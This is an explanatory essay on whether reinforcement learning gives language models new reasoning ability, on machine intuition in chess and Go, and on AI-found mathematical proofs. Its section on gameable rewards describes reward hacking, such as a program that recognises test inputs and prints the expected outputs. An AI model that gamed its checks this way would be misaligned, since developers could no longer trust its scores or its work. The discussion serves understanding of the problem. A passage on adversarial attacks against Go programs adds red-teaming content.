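In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), for example, NVIDIA trained a small model on about 136,000 tasks, including competition mathematics, programming exercises, science questions and logic puzzles. Programs earned partial credit based on the share of tests they passed. The model wrote 16 or 32 answers to each question, and the training software skipped questions on which all answers were right or all were wrong, since these give no training signal. First-try accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on the logic puzzles.

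### New ability, or the same ability made reliable?

Gains like these could mean that the model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If training adds ability, the trained model should still outperform the model before training when both get hundreds of tries.

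It usually didn't. In mathematics, programming and problems that include images, the trained models were well ahead on the first try, but the base models overtook them as k grew. The following results are for a seven-billion-parameter model on competition-style mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved on the first try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
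| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition at least once. The version trained on results solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes good reasoning the base model can already do more frequent, while some rarer solutions disappear.

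A bad argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each try, it solves it at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

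| Chance of success per try | At least once in 16 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 10% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A model that solves a problem in 2% of tries looks incompetent on a normal test, but it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. Training will soon come across a success and reinforce it. A one-in-a-million success needs about 693,000 tries for a 50% chance of appearing at least once, so in practice the model never finds it. Every answer in the group then gets a reward of 0, which makes the mean and every advantage 0 as well. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

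Yue and colleagues suggest that Go is different because a language model has vastly more possible next steps than a Go player. The model can't start from random attempts, so it depends on pretraining to produce anything sensible. In their account, the same pretraining then keeps its attempts close to what it already does.

The main reply was that the training had been too short. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained small models for much longer, and its researchers reported that the models could then solve problems the starting models failed even after many tries. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group that includes NVIDIA researchers, tested this claim on 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 tries on most of them. A later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. On hard graph-colouring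 puzzles, training raised first-try success from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 tries both models solved all the puzzles.

Longer training does extend what a model can do in some areas, though in these tests the model lost more than it gained. ProRL began with a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a much stronger one, so it may have had fewer easy discoveries left to make. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero. In that sense no answer is strictly new, and the practical question is whether training can make an extremely rare answer common.

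Making a model more reliable can let it solve new problems if those problems have several steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million tries (0.5²⁰), which is too rare for training to reward. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 98%, the whole solution succeeds 67% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new step. The criticism that learning from results only makes existing ability reliable is therefore weaker than it sounds.

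### What the studies of 2026 found

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed this kind of growth in an artificial language where they could check every step. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another might let it replace "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter and earned a reward only if the final letter was right. Its answers were limited to 256 tokens. The harder problems took too many single steps to fit within that limit, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

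The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 tries. It first got better at single steps and then began to merge them, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems. Pretraining had contained no merged steps. The result also held to some extent for an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, when it simplified logic circuits.

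Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method in which the model imitates its own successful answers. With the simpler method, the model improved faster at first and then stalled. It copied everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to make the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning also uses failed answers, so steps that appear more often in them than in successful answers become less likely.

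A small experiment by Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 problems that combined them, with 64 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third solved 48% on its first try. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to begin improving.

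Qu then showed the models worked examples of combined operations. After 100 examples, one of the models that had been stuck at zero succeeded in 6% of tries, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practising skills separately does not teach a model to combine them, but practising combined tasks helps.

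Developers normally show a model worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after this step mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. When the researchers instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, it also increased the share of problems the model solved within 32 tries. A possible reason for the difference is that the worked solutions had already taught the model most of what it could have discovered through reinforcement learning.

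These results suggest that both sides were right about different starting points. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on tasks it already solves fairly often, can build new procedures for tasks it rarely solves, and does nothing for tasks it never solves. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of December 2026, which start with richer abilities and get much more training. The results are therefore better evidence of how the method works than of its limits.

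A teacher can help a model with problems it never solves on its own. Cai and colleagues gave models twenty worked solutions in each of three rounds, chosen from problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could do, and followed each round with reinforcement learning. The share of problems that the models solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But this method requires someone who can already solve the problems. To surpass everyone, a model has to work through problems of gradually increasing difficulty, each of which it can occasionally solve. Self-play provides such a sequence automatically in Go, and mathematicians can often create one by breaking a conjecture into lemmas or trying special cases first. It is much harder to say whether one exists for running a company or curing a disease.

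### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect four changes once AI learns mainly from its own experience. Agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and they would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text. Their rewards would come from the effects of their actions, and they could reason in ways that don't resemble human thought.

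The argument about rewards matters most for superintelligence. If a person judges an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the person underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded rewards", which measure consequences. For example, a person could rate a cake recipe after eating the cake. The reward would still come from a person, but it would require no expertise in baking, whereas even an expert who only read the recipe would have to guess how the cake would taste. Other grounded rewards could include exam results for a tutor or the measured strength of a new material.

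Silver and Sutton also give a historical reason not to rely on human thinking. An agent trained to reason like the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved on from these ideas by testing them against the world, and they think AI will have to do the same.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another hundred million by trial and error with a proof checker. This shows that the data a system generates from experience can far exceed the human data it starts from. But a proof checker gives quick results that are practically never wrong, much like scoring a game by the rules of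 Go. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They argue that today's technology is good enough to do so, but report no experiment in which it does.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is acting on this argument by trying to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning instead of human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Four of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn's September report describes the company's funding, staff and aims but no system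 or result. The founders' strong record in games and the investors' confidence don't show that the method works where nobody can simulate the world or say exactly what counts as success.

### When no program can check the answer

No program can check whether a history of the French Revolution gives the right weight to each cause, or whether a legal argument is persuasive. For tasks like these, developers usually rely on human preferences, or on a second model that has learned to predict them. DeepSeek did this in the final stage of training to improve R1's general helpfulness.

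Relying on human judges brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton describe, though the limit is probably higher than the judges' own ability, since many readers can recognise a better novel than they could write. Judging gets harder as the work goes further beyond what any person understands, which is a problem for any attempt to reach superintelligence this way.

People can check a model's answer without checking the reasoning that comes with it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two problems that rewarding only correct answers does not prevent. The written reasoning may be clear but have little influence on the answer, or it may influence the answer but be too vague or incomplete for others to follow. These problems matter little in simple arithmetic, but a patient or a judge may need to know the real reason for a conclusion.

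### Rewards that can be gamed

A reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, is earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program might recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs without computing them.

A model is most likely to game its reward on hard tasks. If it writes a correct program once in 10,000 tries and an incorrect one that passes the tests once in 100, about 99% of the programs that earn a reward are incorrect, so training mostly teaches the model to fool the tests. A stronger optimiser makes this worse because it finds the flaw in the tests sooner. Developers see the score rise whether the model is learning to write correct programs or to fool the tests.

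NVIDIA's report argues that verifiable rewards avoid a weakness of learned judges, which often give high scores to answers that are merely polite or long. That is true when the check covers everything that matters, as with a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem, but most checks cover less. In the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, the reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so answers reached through invalid steps could earn it too. Reinforcement learning favoured valid shortcuts there, probably because they worked more consistently across problems, but it won't necessarily do so elsewhere.

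Grounded rewards are no safer by default. A health agent rewarded for a low resting heart rate and a high step count could earn a high reward by recommending unnecessary heart medication and long walks on a sprained ankle. Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward itself should adapt, so that users' complaints change which measurements count and by how much. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games them, and they admit that it isn't guaranteed to work. This approach works better for small, visible problems than for harm that users notice too late or never connect with the agent.

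### Slow and expensive feedback

AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games. If each result took a month to arrive and a company could run 1,000 attempts at once, that many attempts would take about 400 years. Language models start with far more knowledge and can learn from fewer attempts. But the number they need is still large compared with the number of mergers, criminal trials or new cancer drugs that anyone could try, and many of those attempts would hurt someone.

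An accurate enough simulator could speed up learning, but if the simulator is inaccurate, the agent may learn to earn reward by exploiting its errors. Long tasks are also hard to learn from, because it is difficult to tell which of a thousand earlier decisions caused the final result. Silver and Sutton expect slow feedback to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Slow feedback would also delay progress towards superintelligence in medicine and much of science, while mathematics and programming moved ahead.

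### Models that stop learning once released

AlphaGo Zero could have kept playing and improving indefinitely, but a language model normally can't improve after release because its parameters no longer change. It may make the same mistake for a thousand users, and their corrections won't change it until the developer trains a new version. Hassabis, among others, has pointed out this lack of continual learning.

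One workaround is to let an agent keep notes. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent can learn from experience without changing its parameters, by adapting to the text in its context. A note is enough to record that a particular judge dislikes long filings, but notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as reading the slightly blurry images from one hospital's scanner. People learn these skills through practice, and a model would probably have to change its parameters to learn them.

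Changing a trained network safely is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned earlier. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. Sutton and Javed argue that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating, because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data a big mistake. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

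Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The interview contains an argument for this aim but no demonstration at anything near that scale. The successes of AI trained on synthetic data, including AlphaProof's hundred million generated proofs, are also evidence against Sutton's view of such data, unless proofs tested by a checker count as experience.

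Continual learning would also make AI harder to supervise. Developers now test a fixed model before they release it, and the results apply to every copy. If each copy kept learning from its own users, a hospital's copy and a bank's copy could behave quite differently after a year, and someone would have to keep testing both.

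## Whether machines can have intuition, and better intuition than experts

People tend to call a skill intuition when the person who has it can't explain it, such as a radiologist's ability to read the slightly blurry images from one scanner. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a fast judgement based on recognising patterns rather than explicit step-by-step reasoning. In chess and Go, neural networks already have better intuition than nearly all players, although many people expect intuition to be among the last abilities that machines acquire. Research on human experts gives a fair idea of where else machines could develop better intuition than people.

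### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On his account, a cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Chess was one of his main examples. Grandmasters pick out the promising moves almost at once, while mediocre players often never consider the best one. Simon and William Chase estimated in 1973 that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A master who plays many weaker opponents at the same time hardly calculates, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

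The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of intuition and spent several years working out when this kind of recognition deserves trust. Klein had studied people with excellent intuition, such as nurses who noticed life-threatening infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found cues that were missing from the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman had studied errors, including his own. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after the training school's results showed that his assessments were practically worthless.

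Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed that expert intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. A burning building usually shows some sign that it is about to collapse, so an experienced fire commander can learn to sense it. Share prices lack such cues because they would already reflect any public information that predicted them. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

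Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is sound. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others.

Even experts with good intuition apply it inconsistently. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and compared the two on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no insight that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same case. So a machine can have somewhat better intuition than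 an expert merely by copying the expert consistently, which is easier than having intuitions that no expert has. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues similarly beat their teachers when the teachers' scattered blunders cancelled out.

### Move 37

The nearest thing to intuition in a machine is a judgement that a neural network makes in a single pass, without being able to try an idea and then abandon it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) liken neural networks "very loosely" to intuition and hand-written symbolic programs to logic, because networks are flexible but lack rigour.

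The most famous example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, but nobody can credit it to intuition alone, because AlphaGo also used search, as AlphaGo Zero did later. Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value in games against itself, not from the human games it started with. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, and the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said, in a comment that Google DeepMind still quotes.

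The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A rare move is impressive only if it is good, and people too find moves that other people would almost never play. Google gave the same odds for Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won.

### Chess without search

Researchers can separate intuition from calculation in a chess program by switching off its search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, instead trained a network that never had any search. They took 10 million games that people had played online and had the chess program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds rating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion ratings, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the ratings. To play, it rates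 each legal move and picks the one with the best expected chance of winning, without considering the opponent's reply.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memory can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. The two ratings aren't directly comparable because the groups of opponents are different, but programs presumably exploited mistakes that people missed at that speed.

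Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and the similar Leela Chess Zero, two programs trained by playing against themselves, each with and without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network that proposes moves | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, network that proposes moves | 2292 | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | Not applicable |
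| Stockfish 16, its teacher | Not applicable | 2711 |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566. The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, so it could expect to score less than 10% in a match between them. Intuition alone was therefore enough to beat almost any human at fast chess, but it fell far short of a program that calculates. The transformer's intuition also came from calculation, because a search had produced every evaluation it learned from. People's intuition may develop in a similar way, since they work a pattern out slowly a few times before they recognise it at sight.

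Later networks are stronger. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level in one pass. The study also reports that the network beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0, but this is weaker evidence because grandmasters need a rating of 2500. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognises fortresses, which are defensive positions that the stronger side can't break down. Calculation is of limited use in these positions because looking many moves ahead can reveal only more shuffling of pieces. Still, the best programs combine intuition with calculation. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 and Leela, with search, was rated 3444.

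### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

A network could play this well by recognising the same things as a grandmaster, only more reliably, and up to a point it does. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaZero's network developed many human chess concepts without being trained on human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the early layers of a 270-million-parameter chess transformer with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers, which matter more for the network's playing strength. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people lack, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

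Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the unfamiliar concepts and teach them to people. They treated each concept as a weighted sum of activity in the network. They looked for sums that used as few artificial neurons as possible and stayed higher throughout the continuation AlphaZero preferred than in worse continuations.

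Most of the sums they found were useless or already familiar, so they filtered them. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the final version about the best moves, trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, and tested it on other positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

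Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tackled new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

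Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn advance next to Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. This made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would be lost if Black's pawn were still on its old square. The grandmasters described such ideas as "very interesting" and "not natural".

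Four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles are not much evidence. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The weaker AlphaZero was compared with a copy trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no such control, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed them to look for odd moves. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. The players had plenty of time to think, so the study tested their understanding more than their snap judgement. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that a machine's intuition for a game can contain patterns that the world's best players lack, and that people can learn some of them. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples, as Simon described, which is useful because Schut and colleagues themselves struggled to put the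 concepts into words.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs trained by self-play are much stronger than any human, but a person can beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary steers KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. KataGo badly misjudges how safe the ring is, and the adversary captures the ring. A Go player on the research team learned this strategy and, without a computer's help, won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

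Human amateurs handle such rings easily. More calculation doesn't remove the problem, since the attack worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions per move. The search relies on the network's evaluations of positions, so it repeats the network's mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

- KataGo's developer added hand-made ring positions to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after some retraining the adversary won 92% of games again. The retraining took 8% of the computation that the defence had used.
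- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which the program learned to beat each new adversary and a further adversary learned to beat the program. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, then won 81% of games at a search setting well above the superhuman level.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that too.

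The programs' defences against one ring did not carry over well to others, though people hardly notice the differences between them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces a copy of itself may never explore certain positions, and the copy shares its weaknesses. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, Go is a perfectly regular environment with perfect feedback, but the programs had practised too narrow a part of it. Tseng and colleagues' 2024 results show that a program can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid, though a better defence may have been found since. These mistakes hardly matter in ordinary games, because normal opponents seldom build such rings, but similar weaknesses would matter more in a courtroom, where the other side is paid to look for them.

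### Intuition in language models

Language models process far more human experience than any person does, but most of it is second-hand. In chess, for example, Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that played by continuing the written record of the game, without reasoning between moves. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of their chess puzzles, while a chess transformer with only nine million parameters solved 88.9%. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no known language model had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words as of April 2026.

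Science is a more important test, and the models have done better there. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took the abstracts of recent papers and altered each to report a different but plausible result. Experts and language models had to pick the real version. The researchers calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. The models therefore chose without writing anything, which is about as close to a hunch as a language model gets. On average the models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%, though some of the models' advantage could come from small inconsistencies in the altered text.

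In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would work better in experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of past comparisons and let it look up related papers. On ideas about language processing, it chose correctly 64% of the time, while human experts managed 49%, no better than chance. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoner without this training, also did no better than chance on the full set of ideas. So wide reading and careful reasoning weren't enough without practice and feedback, which a person would also need.

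Neither study shows that models can choose promising research problems. Picking between two finished proposals is easier than recognizing what is worth proposing, and a problem's importance may take decades to become clear. Records also seldom show what would have come of the problems that scientists passed over. Forecasting offers much better feedback because many questions resolve within months, and AI systems have recently matched strong human forecasters in contests. But those systems usually look up the news and reason in writing before they answer, so the contests provide little evidence about their intuition.

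### A radiologist, a trial lawyer and a company head

Radiology is the closest of the three professions to chess. Tumours look alike from one patient to the next, and a biopsy or later scan often shows whether a judgement was right. But an individual radiologist gets little of this feedback. Suppose that six in every thousand screening mammograms show a cancer, and that a radiologist reads 5,000 a year. Over thirty years, her mammograms would show about 900 cancers, and she might never learn which ones she missed, because those patients were later diagnosed at other hospitals. A database that linked three million old mammograms to later diagnoses would contain 18,000 cancers, including those that radiologists missed. A network trained on it could plausibly gain better intuition than any radiologist.

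The network could also go wrong in ways the Go programs illustrate. Its training cases may not include an unusual scanner or a rare disease. And if the database records what radiologists wrote rather than what the patients turned out to have, the network will learn to reproduce radiologists' opinions, including any mistakes they share.

Trial lawyers get good feedback on only some of their judgments. Judges rule on thousands of similar motions, and the rulings are public and arrive fairly soon, so a machine could well develop a better sense than most lawyers of how a given judge will rule. It could well do the same for the value of an ordinary injury claim if someone collects the settlements, many of which are confidential. It is much harder to learn which juror to reject or whether to press a hesitant witness, because juries usually don't explain their verdicts and nobody finds out what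 a different jury would have done. Lawyers who feel confident about these decisions may be mistaken, as Kahneman was about his officer candidates. A machine trained on the same kinds of trials wouldn't necessarily avoid this mistake, although it could compare far more of them than a lawyer could.

A company head's largest decisions are the worst for developing intuition. An acquisition may take five years to succeed or fail, and by then the economy has changed and several other decisions have affected the result. Suppose a skilled executive has a 60% chance of getting each such decision right, and one who guesses has a 50% chance. After ten decisions each, the guesser has a 38% chance of getting at least six right, and the skilled executive has a 37% chance of getting fewer than six. Kahneman and Klein note that many celebrated successes of gut feeling were due more to luck than to genius.

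A machine could learn from acquisitions by thousands of companies, which no executive can do. This would help with the shortage of practice, but less with irregularity, because an acquisition in 1995 may be a poor guide to one in 2026. The records also leave out deals that companies considered and rejected. Nobody currently has the feedback needed to develop reliable intuition for such decisions. A machine should do well at setting prices, managing stock levels and hiring for jobs with many similar applicants, because these parts of the job are more regular and produce many quick results.

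Some environments that are too irregular for people to learn may be regular enough for a machine. Kahneman and Klein require that valid cues exist, not that anyone has noticed them, and the nurses' cues existed before anybody wrote them down. A network that compares millions of cases might find cues too weak for any person to pick up, but it can't find cues that don't exist. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to the task itself. The 20th century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and nobody could have predicted how.

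### Does intuition need a body?

Some people would say that none of this is really intuition, because a network has no body and nothing at stake when it errs. A nurse's hunch about a baby comes with a feeling of unease and draws on years of holding babies. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued that bodily feelings guide good decisions, based partly on patients with frontal lobe damage who keep their intelligence but manage their lives badly.

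An intuition is arguably good if the judgement it produces is good. Damasio's studies of patients suggest that human brains rely on feelings to make judgements, but they can't show that every possible judge must, and the chess networks play at grandmaster level without a body. The feeling that accompanies an intuition is also a poor sign of its quality. When students at top American universities are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, about half say that the ball costs ten cents. That answer feels right, but the ball costs five cents.

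This reply is strongest where judgements can be checked against an agreed result. The objection is stronger where a judgement depends on what a person sees, feels or smells, because a model that gets only the notes will miss the limpness or the smell that alerted the nurse. Cameras and other sensors could supply some of that information. The objection also partly holds where people define what counts as a good judgement, as when a doctor senses how much bad news a patient can take in today. Having been ill or afraid probably helps a doctor do that. A machine might learn it from patients' later accounts of such conversations, but hospitals would have to start asking for them.

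## Reasoning beyond human level: the evidence so far

Reasoning has to test the ideas that intuition suggests. The clearest evidence on whether machines can reason beyond the human level comes from mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can check every step. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a Paul Erdős problem that had been open for 80 years. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

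Solutions to much harder problems came within six months. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Its proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time if an outside force pushes the fluid. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Williams puts the number at 706, while the Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. Three proofs followed in November, and they differ a good deal in how much people contributed to them and how well people understand them.

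### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. The average frequency of primes is predictable, although nobody can see a pattern in exactly where they fall. Near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime. Adding up these frequencies gives an estimate of how many primes lie below x. When x is one billion, the estimate is 50,849,235, which is 1,701 more than the true count of 50,847,534. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is about 31,600 when x is one billion.

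Riemann traced the error to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some that have almost no effect, each zero of this function adds a wave to the count of primes, and the wave's height grows like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. These zeros lie symmetrically around real part ½, so the error stays close to √x only if they all have real part exactly ½, which is the usual form of the hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

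OpenAI had already proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which every zero has a real part below some fixed number smaller than 1. Human experts had worked through that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalisation that covers sequences of primes such as 3, 7, 11, 19, 23, which all leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. He had found the proof with Claude. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper.

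### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, breaks the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns sums over primes and their powers. The simplest of these is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046·√y of log 2π. A zero with real part 0.7 would make it swing by an amount that grows like y^0.7. At y = 10^20, y^0.7 is ten thousand times as large as √y.

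1. The proof combines such sums, with positive weights, so that the total stays below y^(½ + 9ε) throughout a stretch from Y to Y^(3/2). Here ε can be as small as one likes, and there are such stretches however far out one looks.
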